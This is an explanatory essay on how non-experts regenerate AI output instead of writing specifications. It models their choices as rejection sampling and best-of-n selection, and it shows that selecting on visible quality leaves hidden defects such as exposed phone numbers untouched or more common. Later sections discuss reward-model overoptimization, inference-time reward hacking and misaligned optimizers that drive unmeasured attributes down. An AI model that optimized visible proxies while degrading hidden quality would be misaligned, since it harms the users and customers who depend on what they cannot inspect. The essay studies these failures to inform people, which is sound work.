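# What selection optimizes when non-experts regenerate AI output instead of stating what they want

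## How people regenerate AI output instead of saying what they want

Generative AI lets people make software, charts and pictures that they could not make by hand. They usually type a rough request, look at the result, and ask again if it disappoints them. Many never write down what the result has to do. The finished product then depends on which versions they rejected, which one they kept, and whatever the model added to it unasked.

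Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop wants customers to book repairs online. She types a one-line request for a booking page into an AI tool and gets a page with a calendar and a button. The colours are ugly and the button does nothing on her phone, so she asks again. The next version works on the phone but offers slots on Sundays, when the shop is closed. She complains, gets a third version, books a test appointment, sees a confirmation and puts the page online. She never mentioned that two customers who press the button at the same moment must not get the same slot, or that strangers must not be able to read customers' phone numbers. She would have said yes at once if anyone had asked whether she cared about these things.

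A *specification* is an explicit statement of what the result must do, made before any output exists or apart from it. The owner's request names a kind of page but leaves nearly all of its behaviour open. Instead of specifying that behaviour, she uses *regeneration*, asking the model for another version with the same or a slightly changed request. She finishes with *acceptance by inspection*, keeping an output because it looks right or runs, without examining how it works.

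*Visible quality* covers the features of an output that the user can perceive when choosing, such as the colours or whether the button responds. *Hidden quality* covers the features that matter to her but that she cannot perceive then, such as who can read the phone numbers. Whether a feature is visible depends on who is looking and when. A programmer who opened the code might find the exposed list in a minute, and the owner will learn about double bookings when two customers arrive for the same nine o'clock appointment. A *non-expert* is someone who can judge what they can see of an output but not how the model made it, for instance because they cannot read code. The owner is a non-expert in this sense even though she is very likely an expert about bookings.

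### Vibe coding

Researchers have studied this process most closely in software, mostly under the name vibe coding. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and experienced programmer, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025. Karpathy described talking to a coding tool, accepting every change, no longer reading the diffs (the added and deleted lines) and pasting error messages back without comment. If a bug remained, Karpathy would work around it or "ask for random changes until it goes away". Karpathy considered this not too bad for throwaway weekend projects.

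Within weeks, people were using "vibe coding" for any programming with AI. The programmer Simon Willison objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025). He argued that someone who reads the generated code, tests it and can explain it to a colleague is doing ordinary software development. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's software site, makes the same distinction and uses "agentic programming" only for work in which people review the code. It also warns that errors in an unread program may not be apparent to the user.

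In the narrow sense, vibe coding is building software by prompting an AI and judging the running result instead of reading the code. Only people who work this way base the decision to keep a program entirely on what it shows them. People also use the term more loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found many sources that treat vibe coding as a culture of feel and flow, and fewer that treat it as development by people without programming training. In May 2026, Willison (2026) admitted that vibe coding and other AI-assisted programming had started to converge in Willison's own work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves. They count a session as vibe coding when the agent wrote more than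 99% of the code that the developer committed. By that measure, vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions to over 50% within eight months. But the measure can include sessions that aren't vibe coding in the narrow sense, because a developer can let an agent write everything and still read every line.

### The cycle of prompting and trying

Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed 8 hours and 27 minutes of video in which people built software this way while thinking aloud. The developer set a small goal, prompted the model, looked over the generated code, accepted or rejected it, tried the application and spotted something wrong. The developer then reworded the prompt or fixed the code by hand, and repeated the cycle until the application met the goal or the goal had changed.

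Programmers often looked at the code only very briefly. They went by the size of the green and red blocks that mark added and deleted lines, and by function names they recognised; one accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds. When the product was visual, people judged it mostly by appearance. One person making an animated diagram found the first version adequate but not pretty, and spent the next rounds on arrows. People also worked out what they wanted along the way. One developer didn't realise that a chat application needed a stop button until using it. Another wondered aloud how the AI was supposed to build a matchmaking feature that she could not describe herself.

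*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 20 videos about vibe coding that uses grounded theory, a method that derives its categories from the material. Seven videos were live-streamed or lightly edited coding sessions, totaling about 16 hours and 254 prompts, and in the other 13 people gave their opinions of vibe coding. The researchers marked a prompt as "rolling the dice" when it repeated an earlier intention without adding information, such as a rewording, a repeated error message or a bare rejection. These prompts made up nearly 40% of the total for two of the streamers and typically under 20% for the rest. One of the two, an amateur building a website, never opened a file in almost five hours and once sent 31 prompts in a row containing only error messages. The other, a professional working partly outside their field, never read the code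 either. Dice-rolling seems to be related more to not looking at the code and not knowing the subject than to job title, though seven people are far too few to settle it.

All seven streamers mostly refined the first output instead of asking for fresh alternatives, which Chou and colleagues read as a sign of design fixation. Because each version in these recordings usually starts from the one before, a defect that nobody noticed in the first version can remain in the last. Only one commentator recommended running the same prompt through two tools and keeping the better result. Another thought that rerolling suits code badly, because "in programming, one pixel off is a bug", but suits images, because many different pictures can satisfy the same request.

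Most of the people in these recordings were programmers. Sarkar and Drosos dropped a planned comparison with non-programmers because none of their recordings included any. In the other study, five of the seven streamers and ten of the thirteen commentators programmed professionally. They were also performing for an audience, and some accepted code without reading it, partly for show. So there is good evidence for the cycle, but little on how a bicycle mechanic goes through it. She can't skim the code or repair it by hand, so she can only prompt and try the result.

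Written accounts cover a wider range of people, including non-developers. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) draws on 518 passages from 101 blog posts, forum threads and articles. Of the 132 passages about checking, 36% described skipping it, 18% described simply trusting the output, and 29% described manual tests or edits. People who skipped the checks often treated the fact that the program ran as a sign of quality. These are shares of passages, not of people, and those who write publicly about a new craze may not be typical. *Good Vibrations?* (Pimenova, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2025), which uses interviews and posts on Reddit and LinkedIn, found a similar pattern of extensive conversation, few fixed reference points such as tests or worked examples, and improvised checking.

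### Why regenerating looks cheap

Skipping the specification can be sensible. Suppose each try takes the shop owner a minute and she accepts a quarter of the versions she sees. She then needs four tries on average, which take four minutes. If she first spends ten minutes on a specification that raises the share she accepts to a half, she needs two tries on average, for a total of twelve minutes.

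More generally, suppose a try takes *c* minutes, a specification takes *s* minutes to write, and she accepts a version with probability *p* without a specification and *q* with one. Regenerating takes *c/p* minutes on average and specifying first takes *s + c/q*, so writing the specification saves time only when *s* is less than *c*(1/*p* − 1/*q*). With the numbers above, that limit is two minutes, and hardly anyone can write a useful specification that quickly. If a try takes more than five minutes, though, even the ten-minute specification saves time. Chou and colleagues timed one wait at 27 minutes, after a single prompt that asked for everything from a new database to a new design. Waiting took up over a fifth of the time in every session they timed.

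The figures for the shop owner are invented, and the formula treats every try as a fresh draw, although refinements build on earlier versions. More seriously, the formula counts only the defects she can see. A version with an exposed phone list passes her inspection as easily as one without, so the exposure adds nothing to the four minutes. The harm comes later and may fall on her customers. A specification that ruled out the exposure could be worth far more than the tries it saves, but she would not learn this during the session. Written specifications have drawbacks and failures of their own, but users who compare the two methods by experience miss the main benefit of specifications. Speed also draws people in, and it accounts for 62% of the passages about motives that Fawzy and colleagues collected.

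People later spend some of the effort they saved. *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding* (2026), a study with 78 respondents, describes first results that often missed part of what people intended, followed by a tiring loop of re-prompting and checking.

Many users also have no specification in their heads to write down. *RealSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on realistic requests, suggests that people may leave out the behaviour they want because they do not see the value of stating it, or because it is unclear to them too. One of the commentators in the video study said of planning documents that there are many things you do not think about until the AI has to code them. Even people who have complete instructions often pass on only part of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey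 a full set of instructions through a chat window and did so only 34% of the time.

### What the model supplies when the user is silent

A booking page has to do something when two bookings conflict. If the owner doesn't say what, the outcome depends on the model's default, which is what it tends to produce when a request leaves a point open. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) builds an evaluation around requirements that users expect but never state. In one example, a user at a medical appointment asks for Do Not Disturb but may well still need emergency contacts to get through.

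A model's default output often meets requirements that the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They drew up twenty plausible requirements for each of three text tasks, among them travel advice and product descriptions, wrote prompts that stated ten of them, and checked the outputs against all twenty. In 41.1% of cases, the outputs met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations.

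The last two numbers are bad news for the shop owner, if they carry over from text to software. The defaults were weakest on conditional requirements, which fail visibly only when the condition arises, so a few minutes of clicking are least likely to reveal the problem. Newer models have since overtaken the ones Yang and colleagues tested, and the strongest of those did somewhat better than the weakest, so the gap may have narrowed. Defaults also change without notice. One update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. Yang and colleagues think underspecification matters less to ordinary users than to developers, since a user needs only one satisfactory answer. That is true of a travel tip, but the shop owner, who lacks a developer's skills, needs what a developer needs, a page that works for strangers for months.

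For whole programs, knowing what the client wants can make a very large difference. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real Upwork freelance commissions, each worth at least $4,000, and had an AI agent play the client. Two models that worked from the client's first request alone passed every acceptance test on 5% and 6% of the projects. They passed on 39% and 49% when they could question the client before starting, and on 71% and 75% when they had the complete requirements. Part of the improvement is probably technical, because the tests assume agreed inputs and outputs that a first request may not mention. A real client might also have been content with some of the programs that failed.

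In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. Users therefore make most corrections after the output exists, and can correct only what they have noticed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions. Execution decisions would normally include where the booking page stores its phone numbers and who can fetch them.

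Knowing the subject helps. Sessions reached verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28 to 33% of the time when the classifier rated the user intermediate or better. People outside software did nearly as well as software professionals. But Anthropic counts the user's explicit approval as evidence of success, alongside passing tests and saved code, so these rates partly measure whether users accepted the output.

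A default that a user accepts can also shape later output. Sarkar and Drosos describe a developer who asked for historical exchange rates and wanted a range of dates but didn't say so. The model produced a single-date picker, which seemed good enough, so the developer moved on. When the developer later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the application, the new code still fetched one date, probably because it followed the earlier code. Getting a range now meant repairing the code, when a few words at the start would have been enough.

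### Reward and proxy

The owner's verdict on each version, keep or reject, works like a *reward* with two possible values. In machine learning, a reward is a number that scores an output. Her verdict is also a *proxy* for whether the page will serve her shop. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure, as exam marks stand in for understanding. In *reinforcement learning*, a model's outputs receive rewards, and training adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. The owner's choices determine which page goes online, but they don't change the model unless the company behind it collects such choices and trains on them.

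## What happens when a user rejects outputs until one looks acceptable

Suppose the shop owner keeps sending the same request, gets a new page each time, and judges every page by the same standard until she accepts one. The page she keeps is a draw from the model's usual output, weighted by how likely she is to accept each page.

To see why, write *p(x)* for the chance that the model produces a particular page *x*, and *a(x)* for the chance that she accepts *x* when she sees it. The chance that a single try produces *x* and she keeps it is *p(x)a(x)*. Adding these products over all possible pages gives *A*, the chance that a try ends in acceptance at all. For her to keep *x* on the *n*th try, she must first reject *n* − 1 pages, which has probability (1 − *A*)^(*n* − 1), and then get *x* and accept it. Summing over every *n* gives

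*P(x | accepted) = p(x)a(x) / A*

because the series 1 + (1 − *A*) + (1 − *A*)² + … adds up to 1/*A*. Statisticians do the same thing on purpose, under the name rejection sampling, when they need draws from a distribution that they can't sample directly. One consequence is immediate: if the model never produces a certain kind of page in answer to her request, so that *p(x)* is zero, no amount of rejecting will get her one.

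The same product appears in research on models that companies retrain on outputs people chose. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), the chosen outputs follow the model's own distribution multiplied by a weight that depends on people's preferences. The user in that setting compares several candidates side by side, as people do when they enlarge one of four images from Midjourney, an image generator used as the example in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). The shop owner instead sees one page at a time and only accepts or rejects it.

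### Three defects of the booking page

Her real worry is whether the page she keeps has a given defect. The odds of a defect are the number of pages with it for every page without it. If we apply the formula to the pages with the defect and to the pages without it, and divide one by the other, *A* cancels and we get

*odds after acceptance = odds before × acceptance ratio*

The *acceptance ratio* is the chance that the user accepts a page with the defect, divided by the chance that she accepts a page without it.

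To start with the dead button, suppose it affects 40% of the model's pages. She accepts 5% of those, because she sometimes forgets to press the button, and 50% of the others. Out of 1,000 pages, she would accept 20 of the 400 with a dead button and 300 of the other 600. So 20 of the 320 accepted pages, or about 6%, have a dead button. Her acceptance rate for pages with a dead button is a tenth of her rate for the others, so her selection reduces the odds of a dead button from 2:3 to 1:15.

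Now suppose 30% of the 1,000 pages have no access control on the database, so anyone who knows where to look can fetch the customers' phone numbers. The user can't see this, so she accepts half of the exposed pages and half of the others. The ratio of the two acceptance rates is 1, which leaves the odds that a page is exposed unchanged. Of the 500 pages she accepts, 150 are exposed, which is still 30%.

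The last defect is a missing validation check, the code that rejects bad input such as a phone number with too few digits. Suppose 20% of 1,000 pages lack it. The owner tests each page with a made-up number. Pages with the check show an error message, while pages without it go straight to the confirmation, so she accepts 60% of the pages that lack the check and only 40% of those that have it, a ratio of 1.5. Of the 440 pages she accepts, 120 have the defect. Her choices have therefore raised the defect rate from 20% in the model's raw output to about 27%.

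These percentages are invented separately for each defect, so the totals differ. Only the ratio affects the result. If she became half as likely to accept any page, all three shares would stay the same. Selection makes a defect less common if its ratio is below 1 and more common if its ratio is above 1. At a ratio of 1, the defect's share doesn't change.

Tests of generated code have produced cases much like the third class. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared code that a model wrote when given security requirements with code it wrote without them. In one run, the code written to the requirements failed six tasks that the code written without any security reminder passed. Four of these failures happened because the code was stricter than the task called for. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1", and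 another refused to start with the 11-character secret that the benchmark supplied. A user trying both versions with a throwaway password would have kept the laxer one. The other two failures were ordinary coding errors, and six tasks are too few to show how common the pattern is. The stricter program is also not always better.

### More tries and higher standards

The formula no longer includes the number of tries, so an owner who keeps the twentieth page is exactly as likely to have an exposed phone list as one who keeps the first, as long as both apply the same standard. If she rejected the first nineteen pages for their buttons and colours, she learned nothing about the database by doing so, though it may feel like diligence.

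A stricter standard changes the result, but it also takes more tries, 1/*A* on average. Suppose she starts testing the button on two phones and becomes fussier in general, so she now accepts 1% of the pages with a dead button and 25% of the others. Her fussiness only halves her chance of accepting a page with access control, from 50% to 25%, and does the same for a page without it. Suppose she also rejects any page that hiccups during the test booking, so she accepts 45% of the pages without the validation check and 15% of the pages with it.

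| Defect | Share of all pages | Share of accepted pages | Average tries | Share, stricter standard | Average tries, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead button | 40% | 6% | 3.1 | 3% | 6.5 |
| No access control | 30% | 30% | 2.0 | 30% | 4.0 |
| No validation check | 20% | 27% | 2.3 | 43% | 4.8 |

By generating about twice as many pages, she halves the risk of a dead button, but the risk of the exposure stays the same and the missing check becomes much more likely. Being choosy helps only against defects that she can see and counts against a page. Choosing pages for their smoothness harms her when a defect is what makes them smooth, because she becomes more likely to accept a page with that defect.

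The number of tries she needs also grows quickly with the number of features she insists on. If three visible features each come out right in half of the pages, independently of one another, one page in eight has all three right, so she needs eight tries on average. A fourth such feature raises the average to sixteen.

### Stopping at good enough

Most people would give up some of their demands long before the sixteenth try. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) is the classic account of this behaviour, later named *satisficing*. Economists had assumed that people compare all the alternatives and pick the best. Simon thought that real people lack the information and computing power for that, and proposed a simpler rule in which each outcome is either satisfactory or not. His example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and has to answer each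 offer before the next one comes. The seller takes the first offer of at least $15,000, without considering whether a better one might follow.

The owner follows almost the same rule, but she can judge only part of a page's value, while a house seller can judge the whole value of an offer by its price. Simon also allowed for outcomes with several components, each with its own minimum, such as the salary and the climate of a new job. The booking page has several components too, but the owner can check only some of them against a minimum, so a page can satisfy her on everything she can judge and still be useless in other ways.

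Simon called the boundary of the satisfactory the aspiration level, and suggested, as a "vague principle", that it rises when good alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes a house seller who is discouraged by a run of low bids and lowers the price. If the owner lowers her standard in the same way, we can no longer assume it is fixed. Suppose that after a bad hour she accepts 30% of the pages with a dead button and 60% of the others. The ratio of the two acceptance rates has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, and 25% of the pages she would now accept have a dead button. The share with an exposed database is still 30%. If fatigue also makes her more forgiving of error messages, the missing validation check becomes less common again. If she eventually accepts whatever comes next, every ratio is 1, and she gets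 the model's raw mix of pages with all its defects.

Simon noted that choosers can also widen the search instead of lowering their standard, and he expected more persistent choosers to do this more. The owner can do it by rewording her request or trying a different tool. That changes *p(x)* itself, so it can make even defects she knows nothing about more or less likely.

The formula describes only the products that somebody kept, and some people never reach a page they would accept. Of the passages Fawzy and colleagues collected about what vibe coding is like, 11% were about code that broke down or projects that people abandoned.

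### When tries are not independent

Fawzy and colleagues also report projects that took dozens or even hundreds of iterations. In the literature review *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, 49 sources describe cycles of prompting and patching that never converge. Independent tries would rarely go on this long. If the owner had a one-in-four chance of accepting each page, she would need more than thirty tries only about one time in 5,600. The comparison is rough because a project has many features, but bad luck can't explain so large a gap.

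*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) allows a better check. Its researchers had five models write five programs for each of 119 small coding tasks, then tested whether each program worked and withstood attack. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was given only the task, 81.2% of its programs passed both tests. If each try failed independently, at least one of five programs would pass both tests 99.98% of the time. At least one did so for 87.4% of the tasks, and all five failed on the other 15. By this measure, five tries were equivalent to about one and a quarter independent ones. For the four other models, which anyone can download, the figure was between about 1.3 and 1.8.

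The likely explanation is that failures cluster on particular requests. Two fresh answers to the same request may be independent of each other, but some requests produce a flawed answer almost every time. If 40% of all pages have a dead button, it could be that every shop owner faces a 40% risk on each try. Owners can then reduce that risk to 6% by rejecting pages. It could also be that four owners in ten have worded their request so that every page they get has a dead button. Those owners go through an average of twenty pages each before accepting a defective one, so even if all the owners persist, 40% of them end up with the defect.

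*AlignCoder* (2026), a paper on code completion, accounts for correlation between tries by treating them as a smaller number of independent tries. It concludes that extra tries still raise the chance of success substantially. That seems right for the downloadable models, some of which gained 10 to 22 percentage points from four more tries, but Sonnet 5.5 gained only six.

Switching to another company's tool helps less than people might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, mainly on multiple-choice questions. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. The study predates today's models and didn't test whole programs, but it gives some reason to expect the owner's second-best tool to make some of the same mistakes as her best one.

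Tries also depend on each other because most people continue in the same conversation, where the failed version remains in the model's context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that this can make very small models more likely to repeat the failure. For a model with 360 million parameters, the chance of repeating a failed action, among the options that the researchers scored, rose from about 9% to 86% once the context included the failure. Commercial coding tools use far larger models, so this is at most a hint about what happens when a user repeatedly pastes the same error message.

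If the owner asks for changes to the existing page instead of regenerating it, an exposed database will usually stay exposed, so her risk is still about 30%. Each change can also break something she has already checked. For *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers used three AI systems to build four applications, each in four stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation of the code and a modified feature. After every stage, they checked the code against expectations they had written beforehand, and they found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every application and every system. The owner has no such list and is unlikely to repeat all her earlier tests after every change.

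### Defects that come together

The share of pages with an exposed database stayed at 30% because the owner's verdict did not depend on the database. But hidden and visible defects may have a common cause. Perhaps the model sometimes writes careless code that produces both dead buttons and exposed databases. Suppose that 180 of the 300 exposed pages have a dead button, compared with 220 of the 700 safe ones. If she again accepts 5% of the pages with a dead button and 50% of the others, she accepts 320 pages, of which 69 are exposed. The share falls from 30% to about 22%, although she never looked at the database. This kind of correlation is the best argument for judging by appearances, and people rely on it whenever they see a restaurant's clean dining room and infer that the kitchen is clean too.

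There is some evidence for this in code. Ren (2026), in *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation*, proposes measuring how often security fails among programs that work, because those are the ones people are tempted to trust. Ren gives no figures, but those in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* are enough to work out the rate. When Sonnet 5.5 was given only the task, 18.8% of all its programs failed the security tests, compared with only about 4% of those that worked. For the downloadable models, the failure rate was 42% to 48% among all programs and 28% to 31% among those that worked.

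Part of this drop is an artefact. Within rounding, every Sonnet program that failed the functional tests also failed the security tests, probably because a program that doesn't run properly can't pass either set of tests. Nobody would have put those programs online, so rejecting them protects no one. The owner should care about the 4%, which may well be higher for her because the tasks were small and the functional tests were more systematic than a few clicks on a phone.

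Rejecting pages for visible flaws can also make a hidden defect more common among the pages accepted. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that a program can count as secure because it leaves out the operation an attacker would exploit. A booking page that saves nothing can't leak phone numbers. Suppose that 100 of the 700 safe pages are safe for this reason, and that the owner rejects all of them and accepts half of everything else. She would then accept 150 exposed pages and 300 safe ones, raising the share of exposed pages from 30% to 33%. So the acceptance ratio of a hidden defect depends on which visible features accompany it, and she can't find that out by looking at pages.

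### Qualities a buyer cannot check

Some defects are hidden only for a while. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them, from experience goods, which buyers can judge only after buying. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality may remain unclear even after purchase. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, wine as an experience good, and software and repair services as credence goods. The shop owner's own repairs are therefore credence goods, since a customer who gets a bicycle back in working order can't easily tell whether it needed the new chain.

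A single product can have all three kinds of quality. The booking page's colours are a search quality, and how it behaves when two customers want the same slot is an experience quality. Who has been reading the phone numbers is a credence quality, because she may never find out.

Which qualities an owner can select for depends partly on how she tests. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey, found that vibe coders at every level of experience tended to agree that generated code can appear correct and then misbehave when they run it. Someone who runs the program can therefore reject defects that someone who only looks at it would accept. Months of use extend the same test. Suppose half of all booking pages allow double bookings, and that five minutes of clicking never reveals this but a month of use does four times out of five, when customers get double-booked. If the owner rejects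 every page that double-books someone, she keeps defective pages at 0.2 times the rate of sound ones (an acceptance ratio of 0.2), and the share of defective pages among those she still uses falls from 50% to about 17%.

Time doesn't help in the same way with credence qualities, and neither does a wider choice of suppliers. Dulleck and colleagues ran a market experiment with 936 participants in which sellers knew what quality each buyer needed and the buyers did not. When buyers could choose among competing sellers, prices fell and trade increased. But sellers often provided insufficient quality unless the rules required them to provide enough, and competition did not make the market more efficient. Buyers could compare prices but couldn't tell what quality they needed, much as the owner can compare buttons but not databases.

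The comparison is limited because much of the literature on credence goods is about fraud. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses experts who do too little, do too much, or charge for work they never did. A model that leaves a database open isn't charging for repairs, and the omission may be plain error. Real markets for credence goods also often do better than theory predicts, according to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), partly because experts are more honest than pure self-interest would make them. The owner similarly depends on the model's defaults. In the example, they are the only reason 70% of the pages have access control, since she never asked for it.

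## What happens when a user picks the best of several outputs or keeps the better version

So far, the shop owner has looked at one page at a time and kept the first that met her standard. She could instead ask for four pages and keep the one she likes most, whether or not it meets that standard. This is called *best-of-n*, where *n* is the number of outputs.

### A model with two qualities

Give every page a visible quality *V* and a hidden quality *H*, and suppose that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A page with *V* = 1 then looks better than about 84% of the pages the model produces. The correlation *r* measures how closely the two qualities go together. It is 0 if looks reveal nothing about the database, and positive if better-looking pages tend to have safer databases. If the two qualities follow a joint normal distribution, we can split hidden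 quality into two parts:

*H = rV + √(1 − r²) × E*

Here *E* stands for everything about hidden quality that has nothing to do with looks, and it too averages 0. When the owner picks the page with the highest *V*, she raises the first part and leaves the average of *E* where it was. So

*expected hidden quality of the chosen page = r × m(n)*

where *m(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from the bell curve, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

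The table gives the results for three correlations. The example defect is exposing customers' phone numbers, and the 30% of pages with the lowest hidden quality are assumed to have it.

| Correlation | Change in hidden quality, best of 4 | Change in hidden quality, best of 16 | Exposed pages, best of 4 | Exposed pages, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.31 | +0.53 | 20% | 14% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
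| −0.3 | −0.31 | −0.53 | 41% | 50% |

If there is no correlation, comparing more pages doesn't change her risk, just as when her acceptance ratio for a defect is 1. If the correlation is negative, each extra page she compares makes the exposure more likely. The evidence from generated code is mixed. Small programs that worked also failed security tests less often, but a user trying a throwaway password would have preferred the laxer program.

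Comparing more pages brings quickly diminishing returns. To double what she gains from four pages, the owner would have to compare about thirty. She would do better to find a test that correlates more strongly with hidden quality. If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.6, picking the best of four pages improves hidden quality by 0.62 standard deviations, more than picking the best of sixteen with the old test.

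This assumes that she always recognises the page with the highest visible quality. If she instead picks by visible quality plus random noise with variance *s*², because she is tired or one page happened to load slowly, her expected gain is divided by √(1 + *s*²). When the noise varies as much as the quality itself, picking from four pages gains 0.73 in visible quality instead of 1.03. With a correlation of 0.3, it gains 0.22 in hidden quality instead of 0.31. When the correlation is negative, noise reduces the loss in hidden quality.

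Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a page's apparent lead is real. With independent, normally distributed noise, the real share is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and noise. In the example that share is half, so a page that seems two points better than the average page is, on average, only one point better. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply the same idea to best-of-n.

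### How far choosing can move the mix

The *KL divergence* measures how far selection has moved the mix of outputs from the model's original mix. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier the user's selection has made a page, averaged over the pages she ends up with. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank all possible pages from worst to best and let *u*, between 0 and 1, be a page's position. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of *n* draws has density *nu*^(*n* − 1). The average of log(*nu*^(*n* − 1)) under that density is

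*log n − (n − 1)/n*

which comes to 0.64 nats for four pages and 1.84 for sixteen. Researchers long quoted this as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. It is nearly exact when each single output is so improbable that the same one hardly ever turns up twice, which is probably true of whole programs.

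The bound also limits how much choosing can change quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that a divergence of *K* nats can raise a normally distributed quality by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. For the best of four pages, the limit is 1.13 standard deviations, close to the owner's gain of 1.03. The same argument applies to losses, so picking the best of four cannot lower the average hidden quality of her page by more than 1.13 standard deviations either.

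Aouad and colleagues also found that the judge's knowledge limits the gain from selection. They used a large model to represent human taste and label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and smaller models learned from those labels to pick good answers. The gain grew roughly with the square root of whichever was smaller, *K* or the logarithm of the number of labelled pairs. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They conclude that the process resembles choosing among independent draws from a bell curve with noisy preferences, which is good support for using such a simple model here. The results also suggest that someone who has seen few booking systems will soon stop gaining from extra pages.

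### When a neglected quality gets worse

The sign of the correlation depends on why pages differ. Some pages may simply have had more work put into them, which raises both qualities. Others may have had the same amount of work, divided differently, so that one quality gains what the other loses. If the amount of work contributes variance *a* to each quality and the division contributes variance *b*, then

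*r = (a − b)/(a + b)*

The owner's choice improves the database if pages differ mostly in how much work went into them, and harms it if they differ mostly in how that work is divided between the database and the visible page. If the two sources of variation are equal, the choice neither improves nor harms the database. Protecting the database can also make the page less convenient. For example, a login protects the phone numbers but adds a step before the customer can book.

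*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such a conflict when the optimizer is powerful. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited resource. If the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum, because if one were still above it, the machine could reduce that attribute slightly, spend the freed resource on a mentioned one and score higher.

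Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1, and if the other two fall to zero, the total is about 14. Some early steps can be improvements, because the measured attributes may start low enough to be worth raising. The loss can become arbitrarily large if an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough and if raising any attribute far enough is either impossible or not worthwhile.

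Best-of-n on a handful of pages is a much weaker optimizer, since the owner can choose only among pages the model already produces. The theorem describes the direction her choices push when qualities compete, and how bad the outcome could be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person gains if the machine leaves unmentioned attributes as they are, or if the person keeps revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. The second remedy assumes the person can see the current state of everything, but the owner can't see her database.

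### When the highest score misleads

With well-behaved noise, picking from more pages never lowers visible quality. Experiments with automatic judges have found that more selection can eventually make the result worse. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained small models to imitate the preferences of a larger one, which played the part of the human. They then picked the best of up to 60,000 answers by a small model's score and checked the larger model's opinion of the winner. It rose at first and then fell, and a simple curve fitted the results:

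*true score = d(α − βd)*

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *α* and *β* depend on the imitating model. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and declines from there. Larger imitators, and in general those trained on more comparisons, did better.

Gao and colleagues blame the decline mostly on answers unlike those the imitator learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length when the extra text no longer helps. People can also choose options that only appear to match what they want, a source of error that Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out but that is the larger problem for the shop owner.

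Rare but very large errors of judgement can also cause a decline. Suppose one page in a hundred has a dazzling animation that makes the owner prefer it to every page without one, though it is otherwise average. Leaving aside the animation, the visible quality of her pick is about 1.0 above average when she chooses from four pages and about 1.5 above when she chooses from sixteen. It falls to about 1.1 above when she chooses from a hundred, because she will probably have seen at least one animation by then.

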